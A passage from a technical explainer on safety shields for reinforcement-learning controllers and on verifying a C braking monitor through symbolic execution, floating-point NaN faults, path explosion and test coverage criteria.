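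At $d=3$, $v=2$, braking leads to $d=2$, $v=1$ and holding the speed leads to $d=1$, $v=2$. Both states are in the winning region. Accelerating leads to $d=0$, $v=3$, which is outside it, so the shield forbids only acceleration.

So far, the environment has been deterministic. On a slope where a moving vehicle sometimes slides one extra cell, the same procedure gives $d \ge 2$ at speed 2 and $d \ge 5$ at speed 3. At $d=3$, $v=2$, the shield now permits only braking.

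### Three properties and their proofs

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied this method to learned policies. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, its inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The valve rule depends on the past, so a small state machine (an automaton) counts the seconds since the valve last switched. A second automaton describes how the water level can change, with an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and an outflow of 0 to 1. Each state of the game pairs a state from each automaton, giving 602 states.

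The resulting shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is below 4 litres, the shield keeps the valve open, because closing it could lower the level by 3 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove three properties of such shields.

- **Correctness.** Whatever the policy does, the system meets its specification. The shield starts in the winning region and permits only actions that are sure to lead back into it, so staying in the region is an invariant. The shield's own state includes the state of the specification automaton, so any violation would appear as a state outside the region.
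- **Non-blocking.** The shield always leaves at least one action. A state belongs to the winning region only if, for every observation that can come next, some action leads to another winning state.
- **Minimal interference.** The shield forbids an action only if it has to. If it forbids one, the environment has a way to force a violation afterwards using only behaviour that the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which all such behaviour has a positive probability. There the action could lead to a violation no matter what the policy did next, so a shield that has to be correct in every environment that fits the model must forbid it.

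"Minimal" is relative to the model. At 93.5 litres, the shield keeps the valve closed even if the real outflow is a steady litre per second and three seconds of inflow would raise the level only to 96.5 litres.

The proof of correctness also assumes that the tank behaves as the model allows. If it doesn't, the game counts as won from then on, and the shield may permit anything. A real plant therefore needs a way to detect this, such as ModelPlex's model monitor, and a way to respond.

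A shield can also work during training. In the review's demonstration, a simulated delivery drone had to avoid a second drone, which the shield's model represented as trying to hit it. The shielded learner never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed. But it may have learned nothing about avoiding collisions. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that when a shield overwrites a policy's unsafe actions during training, the policy can keep proposing them, so the shield has to stay on afterward.

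### Continuous states need a separate proof

With a finite model, the non-blocking property holds automatically, because the program has deleted every state that lacks a safe action. A real vehicle's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so the deletions might never end. Engineers can instead write the safety rules as formulas over real numbers and have a solver find a permitted action in each cycle, but this doesn't guarantee that a permitted action exists. In the cell example, the rule "the next move must not hit the wall" is not sufficient, because no action satisfies it at $d=0$, $v=2$.

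The missing fact is

$$\forall s \in W\ \ \exists a\ \ \forall s'\ (s \xrightarrow{a} s' \Rightarrow s' \in W),$$

where $W$ is now a set that the engineer proposes. Logicians call a specification realizable if the controller can meet it whatever the environment does. For the braking vehicle in the previous section, full braking is always such an action. With many interacting rules, the answer is seldom so obvious.

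Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check by computer before deployment that a shield will always have an action that satisfies its rules. Their procedure treats the sensor readings and the shield's memory as values the environment chooses, and decides whether the shield has such an action for every choice the environment can make. No algorithm can decide this for all rules that refer to earlier values of real-valued variables, so they restrict the rules to ones where the relevant part of the next state follows from the current state and action, and prove that the question is then decidable.

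The method was tested on a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles using 23 distance readings. One set of rules prevented collisions. Another stopped the robot from repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps, to keep it from going in circles. If the robot remembers too many past actions, these rules can forbid every action. The check showed that this could happen with a memory of 100 steps, although it never did in 500 test episodes, so such states may be too rare for testing to find.

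With a verified setting, the collision rules alone eliminated collisions for all five policies tested, including one that had no access to its distance readings and had crashed in 78% of runs without a shield. That policy reached its target in only 40% of runs, because the robot often moved back and forth until time ran out. Adding the rule against repetition, and choosing the permitted action closest to the policy's, raised this to 69%. Collisions also returned, at a rate of about 1%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to obstacles that the sensors missed. The proof shows that a permitted action exists for every set of readings, but it does not rule out collisions with obstacles missing from those readings.

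The check can also reject rules that would have worked, because it requires an answer in every state within the declared range, including states that a shielded robot can never reach. It also does not limit how long the solver takes in each cycle. Corsi and colleagues reduce this computation by using a shield only in regions where network verification has found unsafe behaviour.

### Grids and the number of states

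Another approach divides the continuous states into a grid of cells and plays the finite game on the cells. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this automatically. The model includes a transition from one cell to another if any point in the first can reach any point in the second, so a shield for this model is also a shield for the continuous plant.

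That theorem requires the complete set of transitions, which no algorithm can compute for all the systems the tool accepts. The tool instead simulates the plant from a regular sample of points in each cell. This can miss a transition, which can make an unsafe action look safe. Engineers therefore still have to test the shield, and the tool's developers recommend statistical checks for this.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) describes a trade-off in cell size. Small cells produce too many states to handle, while large ones make the model so imprecise that it may contain no safe controller. Suppose a vehicle moves one metre per step through cells ten metres long. Some point in each cell lies within a metre of the next cell, so the model has to allow the vehicle to enter a new cell at every step. In the model, the vehicle can therefore travel ten times as fast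 as in reality.

The paper changes the coordinates so that a coarse grid fits the problem. In the cell example, the thresholds 0, 0, 1 and 3 follow the formula $v(v-1)/2$, which is the distance the vehicle covers while braking. If the program stores $d - v(v-1)/2$ instead of $d$, the edge of the winning region lies at zero for every speed, and a few large cells can represent the region exactly.

The number of variables is the harder problem. With $n$ cells for each of $k$ variables, the grid has $n^k$ cells. A vehicle with 100 distances and 4 speeds has 400 states, two such vehicles together have 160,000, and three have 64 million. Leaving out variables that do not affect safety reduces the number of states. The review reports shields for models with billions of states, but each additional variable still multiplies the total.

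Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid the product of the agents' models by computing a separate shield for each agent. Their example is a line of cars, each of which must stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the next. Without further assumptions, no shield exists that uses only one car's view, because the car behind could ram that car and bring it to a halt, leaving it unable to control its distance to the car in front. Each car's shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees.

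Each car relies only on guarantees from the cars behind it, and the rearmost car relies on no other car, so the argument is not circular. The cars do not have to communicate on the road.

For three cars, two of them controlled, the team stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum distance cut to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For ten cars and the full 200 metres, the program computed one car's shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for the others. Separate shields may forbid some manoeuvres that would be safe if the cars coordinated. They also require someone to devise suitable guarantees, which the paper calls an art.

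### When some risk is unavoidable

If every action has even a small chance of ending in a crash, the winning region is empty. A probabilistic shield tolerates a limited risk instead, using a Markov decision process, a model that gives each possible next state a probability. In the version the review describes, the shield permits an action if the best possible behaviour afterwards keeps the probability of a crash within the next $h$ steps below a threshold. The horizon $h$ has to be finite because a small risk that recurs at every step eventually makes a crash nearly certain.

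The risk over a whole run can still exceed the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and a shortcut carries a 10% risk of crashing each time while the normal route carries none. The shield permits the shortcut at every step, because the policy could always take the normal route afterwards. A policy that takes the shortcut four times has a 34% chance of crashing. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small number of violations during training with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%.

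Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can fully repair this. For example, a fair coin might send a robot to room 1 or room 2, each with a safe door and a fatal one, when the permitted risk of death is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal door only in room 1 is acceptable, as is one that takes it only in room 2. A shield that allows both policies must permit the fatal door in each room, so it also allows a policy that takes the fatal door in both, and the robot always dies. For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are models where a shield cannot be safe and also allow every safe policy. At a threshold of 0, a shield can do both, as with the water tank.

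The difficulty comes from the arbitrary-output assumption, because in room 1 the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room 2. Heck and colleagues therefore look for safe shields that would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. Their method starts from a zero-risk shield and adds permissions one at a time, checking the total risk after each. It must add them between runs, because adding them during a run could permit the fatal door in room 1 on one run and the fatal door in room 2 on another, a combination that is unsafe even though each permission is safe on its own.

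In one test, on a model of a device that manages its power, a greedy policy reached a bad state with probability 0.479. A common heuristic shield, which blocks actions much riskier than the safest one, allowed every action. With a threshold of 0.05, the new method kept the probability at 0.047 and allowed 84% of the policy's actions, compared with 77% for a zero-risk shield.

### When the probabilities are unknown

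Those guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are exact, but engineers usually estimate them from data. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each probability with an interval and let the environment choose the worst value inside it. Their shield also gets round the problem of the two rooms by asking the policy for more information. The policy starts with a risk budget $p$, and with each action it must say how much budget $v(s')$ it would have in each possible next state. The shield accepts action $a$ with current budget $y$ only if

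$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, v(s') \le y,$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains all the probability distributions that fit the intervals. In the example, the policy has to assign its whole budget to one room before the coin lands.

Each $v(s')$ must also be at least the lowest worst-case risk that the policy can achieve from $s'$. This makes the shield non-blocking, because the safest action always fits the budget. It also makes the shield safe, because a state that violates the specification needs a budget of 1 and the average budget never rises above $p$, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed $p$.

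With at least 95% confidence, the true probabilities all lie inside the intervals estimated from samples, and if they do, the risk is at most $p$. Sampling alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. If an action never causes a crash in 1,000 tries, a 95% interval for the crash probability still extends to about 0.37%. The method therefore has to assume either that engineers know which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

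In experiments, shields built from single best estimates often violated the safety threshold when data were scarce, while the interval shields met it. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes with each of three random seeds, so the proof supports the guarantee better than the experiments do. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield existed.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same worst-case reading for policies that learn from a fixed set of data. When a policy collects its own data, a cautious shield can block the actions that would narrow the intervals. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study recomputing the shield as data arrive. If an action's estimated risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a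 robust shield blocks it, while an optimistic one permits it, which yields more data about the action.

Their shield also ignores the risk the policy has already taken, so the system can reach a state where no action meets the limit. The shield then permits every action whose probability of staying safe is within a set margin of the best available. The policy can continue, but the limit no longer holds from that state on.

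## Symbolic execution of the monitor's code

Engineers still have to check the program that implements a proved switching rule or a computed shield. Symbolic execution, which runs code on symbols instead of numbers, can cover every path if the program is small. Following a path once covers all the inputs that would take it. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, date the idea to the mid-1970s. The technique became practical only when SMT solvers improved, according to the survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025).

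The braking vehicle's monitor is a short C function. It takes the gap in metres, the speed in m/s and the policy's command in m/s², and returns the acceleration sent to the motor and brakes.

```c
#define A 2.0    /* strongest acceleration */
#define B 5.0    /* braking */

double monitor(double gap, double speed, double cmd)
{
    double limit = 10.25 + 0.5*speed
                 + (speed + 1.0)*(speed + 1.0)/10.0;

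    if (gap < limit) return -B;   /* too close: brake */
    if (cmd < -B)    return -B;   /* clamp from below */
    if (cmd > A)     return A;    /* clamp from above */
    return cmd;                   /* pass the command on */
}
```

The variable `limit` is the threshold in the proved switching condition, which is 64.35 m for this vehicle at 20 m/s. The next two tests clamp the command between −5 and 2. Autopilots use similar range checks, and *Understanding Bounding Functions in Safety-Critical UAV Software* (2021) examines those in Paparazzi, an open-source drone autopilot.

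### From symbols to test inputs

A symbolic execution engine works through the function like this:

1. It gives each input a symbol: $g$ for the gap, $v$ for the speed and $c$ for the command. A table called the symbolic store records what each variable holds in terms of these symbols. The path condition, the formula that an input must satisfy to get this far, starts out as "true".
2. At an assignment, the engine updates the store. Here `limit` becomes $L(v) = 10.25 + 0.5v + (v+1)^2/10$.
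3. At a branch, it asks the SMT solver which outcomes the path condition allows. Since $g < L(v)$ can be true or false, the engine forks. It copies its state, adds $g < L(v)$ to one path condition and $\neg(g < L(v))$ to the other, and continues with both copies. If only one outcome were possible, it would follow only that one.
4. At an assertion, a line stating a property that must hold, it asks the solver for an input that satisfies the path condition and violates the property.
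5. At the end of a path, it asks the solver for numbers that satisfy the path condition. These numbers are a test, which an engineer can run on the ordinary compiled program.

The symbol $c$ stands for an arbitrary network output, so the engine does not have to follow the paths through the network, which far outnumber those through the monitor.

The function has four paths:

| Path | Path condition | Output | Test: gap, speed, command |
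|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $g < L(v)$ | −5 | 60, 20, 1 |
| 2 | $\neg(g < L(v)) \wedge c < -5$ | −5 | 70, 20, −8 |
| 3 | $\neg(g < L(v)) \wedge \neg(c < -5) \wedge c > 2$ | 2 | 70, 20, 3 |
| 4 | $\neg(g < L(v)) \wedge \neg(c < -5) \wedge \neg(c > 2)$ | $c$ | 70, 20, 1 |

Suppose the engineers assert that the output $r$ always satisfies $-5 \le r \le 2$. On the first three paths, the output is a constant within this range. On path 4, the output is $c$, and both $\neg(c < -5)$ and $\neg(c > 2)$ hold. For real numbers, these conditions mean $c \ge -5$ and $c \le 2$, so the property holds for every real input.

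### Starting from a concrete run

Concolic execution, whose name blends "concrete" and "symbolic", runs the program on concrete values and records the branch conditions symbolically. The engine then negates one condition at a time, keeps the conditions before it, and uses the solver to find an input that satisfies them all.

Suppose the first input is a gap of 70 m, a speed of 20 m/s and a command of 1 m/s². This run takes path 4, and the engine records the path's three conditions. If the engine negates the third condition, the solver might return a command of 3 m/s², which takes path 3. Negating the second might give a command of −8 m/s² and path 2, and negating the first might give a gap of 60 m and path 1. The engine then stops because it has tried both outcomes of every branch it met.

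A concolic engine can run code that it cannot translate into formulas, such as a manufacturer's routine for smoothing the gap readings. But without a formula, it cannot compute which raw reading would trigger the brakes, so it may never test the braking path. An input can also take a different path from the one the engine predicted. Baldoni and colleagues cite rates above 60% for such mismatches in the concolic tool SAGE. The method is still good at finding bugs. Microsoft has run symbolic execution tools around the clock since 2008, and they found nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing (testing with altered input files) revealed during the development of Windows 7.

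### KLEE

In 2008, Cadar, Dunbar and Engler tested their symbolic execution engine, KLEE, on all 89 programs in GNU COREUTILS, which provides the basic commands of many Unix systems. KLEE ran for about an hour on each program, and its tests covered 84.5% of the lines of code, compared with 67.7% for the tests the developers had written over fifteen years. Across 452 programs in several collections, KLEE found 56 serious bugs. Ten were in COREUTILS, and three of those dated back to at least 1992.

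One of the old bugs was in `pr`, which lays out text for printing. The programmer had assumed that the remainder of a division by $T$ is between 0 and $T$. In C, the remainder can be negative if the number being divided is negative, and backspaces in the text could make that number negative. The program then wrote past the end of a buffer.

### The command that is not a number

The monitor has the same kind of fault, because it relies on a rule of ordinary arithmetic that fails in floating-point arithmetic. The standard floating-point format includes a value called not-a-number, or NaN, which results from invalid operations such as 0/0. A network can produce NaN if an intermediate result overflows to infinity and a later step multiplies it by zero. *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (Gilot, Bergström and Darulova, 2026) reports a similar overflow in a function from Apache Spark,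 a widely used data-processing framework.

Every test with `<`, `>`, `<=`, `>=` or `==` is false if one side is NaN. If the gap is 70 m, the speed is 20 m/s and the command is NaN, `cmd < -B` and `cmd > A` are both false, so the function returns NaN. The proof over real numbers fails at the step from $\neg(c < -5)$ to $c \ge -5$, since NaN satisfies the first but not the second. The motor's behavior then depends on the code that receives the value. If that code converts it to an integer, the C standard does not define the result.

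A solver with floating-point support returns $c = \text{NaN}$ as a counterexample on path 4. Random testing could easily miss it, because a tester who draws commands from the range −10 to 10 will never try a NaN, even though about one in 2,048 bit patterns of a C `double` is one.

A NaN gap is more dangerous. If the range finder's software reports a lost signal as NaN, `gap < limit` is false and the distance check has no effect. At 20 m/s and 12 m from the obstacle, the function would pass on a command to accelerate at 2 m/s². The range assertion would not detect this, because 2 is within the range. The engineers need a second assertion, that either the output is −5 or `gap >= limit` is true. They also have to write their assertions so that NaN fails them. A check that reports an error if `r < -B || r > A` misses NaN as the monitor does, because both comparisons are false.

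The repair is to reverse the tests, so that the policy's command passes only if a comparison succeeds:

```c
    if (!(gap >= limit)) return -B;
    if (!(cmd >= -B))    return -B;
    if (cmd > A)         return A;
    return cmd;
```

The new function behaves the same as the old one for real numbers. A NaN gap, speed or command now leads to braking. The third comparison can stay as it was, because a NaN command never reaches it. Both assertions hold on all four paths.

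Infinite values can still pass the check `gap >= limit`. If a faulty sensor driver reports both an infinite speed and an infinite gap, the limit is also infinite and the comparison is true. The Software Engineering Institute's C coding standard recommends testing inputs explicitly for NaN and infinity. In the ASTM standard's architecture, the input manager could do this before the monitor runs.

Verification tools can check for NaN faults automatically. Gilot and colleagues extended Stainless, a verifier for the programming language Scala, to require a proof at every comparison that neither side is NaN. For example, it flagged a clamp function that shortens a vector if its length exceeds a maximum, because the function never shortens the vector when the maximum is NaN. On 103 functions from public code repositories, Stainless either proved the stated property or found a counterexample in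 82% of cases.

Engineers could avoid NaN by storing distances in millimetres and speeds in millimetres per second, both as integers, but integers can overflow. In these units, the square of any speed above 46.3 m/s is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, and a monitor could encounter such speeds on a motorway with no speed limit. Stainless found an overflow of this type in code from the chess site Lichess, where a function that computes a player's accuracy could return a negative percentage. That overflow matters little in chess because the counterexample needed over a billion moves.

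### The same clamp on a real drone

A repaired source file can still produce faulty machine code. In the forum thread *ROS2 Offboard*, a developer describes controlling a drone that runs PX4, another open-source autopilot, by sending it only accelerations. The developer set the velocity fields to NaN, PX4's convention for no velocity request. This worked in simulation, but the real drone began to descend.

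The cause was a clamp with the same two comparisons as the monitor's. Under the rules of C++, it should have left NaN unchanged. jmltt, in *Platform-Specific PX4 Bug*, reported the problem to ModalAI, the maker of the drone's computer, and an engineer there traced it to the compiler. The compiler had turned the upper half of the clamp into a single instruction that returns the smaller of two values. On that processor, the instruction returns 1 when given NaN and 1, so the missing velocity request became a request to descend at the maximum speed of 1 m/s. An explicit check for NaN solved the problem, and ModalAI submitted a fix for the next PX4 release.

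With that compiler, the original braking monitor could turn a NaN command into 2 m/s², full acceleration. This output would be in range, and symbolic execution of the source code would not predict it. Compiler options such as GCC's `-ffast-math` can cause similar problems. This option lets the compiler assume that NaN never occurs, so it may turn `!(cmd >= -B)` back into `cmd < -B`. CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks generated monitor code against its specification, addresses part of this gap between source code and machine behavior.

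### Engines and floating point

An engine can also miss the NaN fault because of how it handles floating-point numbers. KLEE replaces a symbolic floating-point value with one concrete value, because no suitable floating-point solver existed when it first appeared. If it picked zero for all three of the monitor's inputs, it would follow only path 1, where the vehicle brakes, and report no errors.

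In 2017, Liew, Schemmel and colleagues, in *Floating-Point Symbolic Execution*, described two versions of KLEE that keep such values symbolic. Two teams had built them independently, without knowing of each other's work. Both found that solving floating-point formulas remained hard. Hughes, Schemmel and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed Fixed-Point and Floating-Point Symbolic Execution*, report how large the trade-off is:

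| Version | Branches covered | Run time (minutes) | Real errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KLEE | 688 | 37 | 1 |
| KLEE with symbolic floating point | 564 | 784 | 20 |
| KLEE with a fixed-point approximation | 420 | 219 | 11 |

Standard KLEE covered the most branches but found the fewest errors. Running a branch with one value does not test how it handles other values, and the monitor's last line needs to be tested with NaN in particular.

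Another approach is bounded model checking, which translates a program's behaviour up to a fixed number of steps into a formula. According to *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs* (2020), tools such as CBMC convert floating-point operations into operations on individual bits. This keeps NaN in the analysis, although the formulas can be large.

### Path explosion

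Four paths are easy to check, and because the monitor has no memory, checking one cycle is enough to cover them. Suppose the engineers want a smoother ride, so they limit the rise in output to 1 m/s² per cycle. The monitor must now store its previous output in a variable `last`, which starts at 0. Its upper clamp becomes the smaller of `last + 1` and `A`. If the code computes this value without a branch, each cycle still has four paths.

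An engine that follows the monitor over several cycles has to combine the four paths through each cycle. Two cycles have 16 paths, and ten cycles, or five seconds of driving, have $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$. All of these paths are possible, because the gap, speed and command can change freely between cycles. At a millisecond per path, exploring ten cycles takes about 17 minutes and exploring twenty takes about 35 years.

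Loops have the same effect within a cycle. In KLEE, each further iteration of a loop creates a new path, as *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) explains with an example that reaches about $2^{100}$ states. That work uses a language model to choose which paths to explore first. *Empc* (2025) picks a small set of paths that together cover the code. Both can find bugs sooner, but neither makes a proof easier, because a proof needs every path.

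If the monitor has no loops, the number of paths per cycle is finite, and careful coding can keep it small. The robot in the experiments by Kim and colleagues had 23 distance readings. A loop that checks every reading and sets a flag when one is too short has $2^{23}$ paths, over eight million. A loop that returns at the first short reading has 24 paths. Code that computes the smallest reading without branching and then tests it once has two. If that code uses C's `fmin`, however, it needs a separate check for a dead sensor that returns NaN, because `fmin` ignores a NaN when the other value is a number.

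**Path merging.** An engine can join two paths where they meet again and describe the result with a conditional expression. Write $\text{ite}(p, x, y)$ for "$x$ if $p$ is true, otherwise $y$". The repaired monitor without memory then has a single result:

$$r = \text{ite}\big(g \ge L(v),\ \text{ite}(c \ge -5,\ \text{ite}(c > 2,\ 2,\ c),\ -5),\ -5\big).$$

Ten cycles now produce one state with ten such expressions. Baldoni and colleagues point out that this kind of merging loses no precision but makes the solver's formulas harder. The solver may have to consider the same combinations that the engine avoided, although it can often rule out many at once. *SseRex* (2026), a tool for analysing programs on the Solana blockchain, merges states after each loop that reads the accounts. Without merging, reading three yes-or-no fields for each of ten accounts would create $(2^3)^{10}$ states, about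 a billion. Engines that hold only one state at a time cannot merge states directly. For the Java engine Symbolic PathFinder, *Technical Report* (2026) describes an alternative that summarises a stretch of code in advance.

The engineer can use one-step induction to avoid analysing a sequence of cycles, by treating `last` as another symbol and assuming only that it lies between −5 and 2. This applies the argument for the vehicle's stopping condition to the program's memory. On paths 1 and 2 the new output is −5. On path 3 it is the smaller of `last + 1` and 2, which lies between −4 and 2. On path 4 the command has passed both clamps, so it is also in the range. Checking these four paths is enough to show that the new value of `last` is always in the range, and since `last` starts at 0, it stays there for any number of cycles.

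Induction can also find faults that take several cycles to appear. Suppose a programmer forgets `A` and clamps the command only to `last + 1`. Starting from 0, the output can rise to 1 and then 2, both within the range, and can leave the range only in the third cycle, when it reaches 3. The inductive check finds the error in one step, with `last` equal to 2 and a command of 3.

However, it can raise false alarms. If the engineer assumes nothing about `last`, the solver may set it to −20. With a safe gap and a command of 0, the correct monitor returns −19, which violates the range. The monitor can never reach this state, so the engineer has to add an assumption that excludes it and check that every cycle preserves that assumption.

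### Results on railway software

*Automatically Generating Test Cases for Safety-Critical Software via Symbolic Execution* (2022) tested the method on industrial control code. Its tool, Tecs, uses KLEE on programs written in SCADE, a language for safety-critical systems. SCADE's restrictions keep the number of paths finite. The 37 programs came from onboard train software, and each had between 30 and 1,011 lines of C, not counting data definitions.

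Tecs finished on every program without an artificial limit on the search. The program with the most paths, which supervises trains during shunting, had 3,367. Only eight programs took more than a minute, and the slowest took 31 minutes although it had only three paths. In the twelve programs where the team examined the solver's work, no query took more than a millisecond. The time in the slow runs went to setting up large input structures.

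None of the generated tests failed until engineers added assertions from the written requirements, which took a few minutes per test. The tests then exposed seven unknown faults in four programs, including an array update that began at the second item instead of the first. The team also ran AFL, a popular tool that mutates inputs at random and keeps those that reach new code, for five hours per program. AFL's tests achieved lower coverage than those from Tecs on 28 of the 36 programs where it worked, by a median of 26 percentage points.

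Tecs did worse than engineers on behaviour that unfolds over many cycles. When a train in shunting mode waits too long for a message from the ground, the software should assume that the ground equipment is not responding. Tecs never reached that behaviour because it does not follow a program that stays in the same state for several cycles. Engineers who spent 16 hours writing tests by hand did reach it, because the requirements mentioned it. A monitor that waits several cycles before accepting a sensor's readings again would also need hand-written tests for that behaviour.

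### What exhausting the paths proves

If the engine follows every path to its end and the solver answers every query, the assertions hold for every input. For the repaired braking monitor, this covers all $2^{192}$ combinations of three floating-point values, too many to test one by one. The result depends on the engine and solver being correct, and on the engine handling arithmetic as the processor does. If a time limit stops the search or the solver fails to answer a query, the engineers have tests but no proof that the assertions hold.

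The assertions themselves may be wrong. Suppose the programmer had mistakenly used the stopping condition as the threshold, which gives 50 m at 20 m/s. The assertion that the policy acts only if `gap >= limit` would still hold on every path because it uses the same wrong threshold, but the monitor would brake too late, as in the earlier example. A better assertion comes from the plant model and requires that the vehicle can still stop in time at the next check, even after half a second of full acceleration. The solver would then find a counterexample, such as a gap of 50 m, a speed of 20 m/s and a command of 2 m/s².

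Such an assertion needs some tolerance. Its formula is arranged differently from the code's, so floating-point rounding can make the two disagree by around $10^{-14}$ m at a gap of 64 m, and the solver will report that difference as a violation. Adding a millimetre to the threshold and limiting the inputs to physically possible values prevent this.

Missing assertions are harder to notice. By itself, KLEE checks for low-level errors such as invalid memory accesses and divisions by zero. Cadar and colleagues acknowledge that the developers' tests compared the output with the expected result, which KLEE's did not. An engine that checked the original monitor only for low-level errors would not report a returned NaN as an error.

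A path condition also doesn't capture when the function runs. The 64.35 m threshold is based on a check at least every half second, but the function computes the same output for the same inputs even if it runs a second late. Engineers need a separate analysis of the function's running time and how the processor schedules it.

Finally, the engine needs a model of any code it cannot execute symbolically. For KLEE's original experiments, Cadar and colleagues wrote about 2,500 lines of code to model roughly 40 operating-system calls. Mathematical functions such as the exponential also need models, because SMT solvers do not support them directly. Gilot and colleagues replace each function with a few properties, such as the range of its output, and check those properties against an implementation. If an engineer models a monitor's range finder as always returning a finite distance, the engine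 will never try a NaN gap, and it will pass the original monitor's distance check as correct.

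## Coverage criteria and the tests they demand

When a symbolic execution engine runs out of time, or people write the tests by hand, engineers need a rule for deciding when they have tested enough. A coverage criterion provides one by specifying which parts of a program the tests must run. A tool records which parts the tests have covered.

Suppose a monitor must brake if an obstacle is close and the vehicle is closing in on it, or if the vehicle is outside its permitted area. Otherwise it passes on the policy's command:

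```c
double out = cmd;
if ((close && closing) || outside)
    out = -B;
return out;
```

### From statements to paths

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Here one test is enough, with a vehicle approaching a nearby obstacle. Suppose the programmer had written `out = 0.0` in the first line. The test would still pass because the third line overwrites that value, but on a clear road the monitor would return 0 regardless of the policy's output.

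Branch coverage requires every decision to be true in at least one test and false in at least one other. The second test, on a clear road, exposes the stray zero. But suppose the programmer typed `||` instead of `&&`. A test with all three conditions false and a test with only `outside` false would both pass despite the error. The monitor would then brake a vehicle parked close to a wall even as the vehicle moved off, so it could never drive away.

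Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own. Three conditions have eight combinations:

| Close | Closing | Outside | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | F | no |
| F | F | T | yes |
| F | T | F | no |
| F | T | T | yes |
| T | F | F | no |
| T | F | T | yes |
| T | T | F | yes |
| T | T | T | yes |

For each condition, the tester looks for two rows that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. If each row is written as three letters, the pair for `close` is FTF and TTF, the pair for `closing` is TFF and TTF, and the pair for `outside` is TFF and TFT. The four tests TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT therefore satisfy MC/DC. They also catch the mistyped `||`, because the faulty code brakes on TFF. A decision with $n$ conditions needs at least $n+1$ tests, so ten conditions may need only 11 tests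 instead of 1,024.

Those four tests can still miss a dangerous fault. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes `close && (closing || outside)`, all four pass, and they satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code too. Yet a vehicle that leaves its area with no obstacle nearby would keep going. Testing `outside` with FTF and FTT instead would expose the fault. There are only eight combinations, so it makes sense to run them all.

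Path coverage requires a test for every route through the program. It can find faults that arise from two decisions together. Suppose a wet road or a heavy load each reduces the available braking from 5 to 2 m/s², and the code says:

```c
double brake = 5.0;
if (wet)    brake = brake - 3.0;
if (loaded) brake = brake - 3.0;
```

One test on a wet road without a load and one on a dry road with a load satisfy MC/DC, since each decision has a single condition. Path coverage also requires a test on a wet road with a load. In that case `brake` becomes −1, so the formula $v^2/(2B)$ gives a stopping distance of −200 m at 20 m/s, and the monitor accepts any gap.

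Even path coverage needs only one input per path. The four tests in the previous section covered every path of the original braking monitor, but none used a NaN input.

### Unreachable paths

Sometimes no test can cover a path. Suppose a cautious programmer adds a line to the repaired braking monitor, just after the check that the gap is at least `limit`:

```c
if (gap < 10.0) return -B;
```

To reach this `return`, an input must satisfy

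$$g \ge 10.25 + 0.5v + \frac{(v+1)^2}{10} \quad\text{and}\quad g < 10.$$

If the speed $v$ is never negative, the right-hand side of the first inequality is at least 10.35. The gap would have to be at least 10.35 m and less than 10 m, so an SMT solver can report that the path condition is unsatisfiable. This is a proof that no input can reach the path, which even a million tests that failed to reach it would not provide.

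The proof depends on the assumption about speed. Without it, the solver can return a gap of 9.5 m and a speed of −5 m/s, which describes a vehicle in reverse. The engineers then have to decide whether the monitor must handle reversing. If so, the line needs a requirement and a test. If not, they should enforce the assumption and delete the line.

### Testing the tests

The path tests for the braking monitor used gaps of 60 m and 70 m at 20 m/s. They would pass with almost any threshold between those values, although the correct one is 64.35 m. Boundary-value tests use inputs at or just beside a threshold. At 19 m/s the threshold is 59.75 m, which a computer can store exactly. With a command of 1 m/s², the monitor should brake at 59.74 m and pass the command on at 59.75 m. If both tests pass, the monitor's threshold at that speed is within a centimetre of the correct value. Since the threshold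 is a quadratic function of speed, the engineers should repeat the tests at two or more other speeds.

Mutation testing checks whether a set of tests would notice a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. A surviving mutant may point to a missing test. For the repaired monitor, four possible mutants give these results:

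| Change to the code | Four path tests | Two boundary tests |
|---|---|---|
| `0.5*speed` becomes `-0.5*speed` | killed | killed |
| the first `speed + 1.0` becomes `speed - 1.0` | survives | killed |
| `gap >= limit` becomes `gap > limit` | survives | killed |
| `cmd > A` becomes `cmd >= A` | survives | survives |

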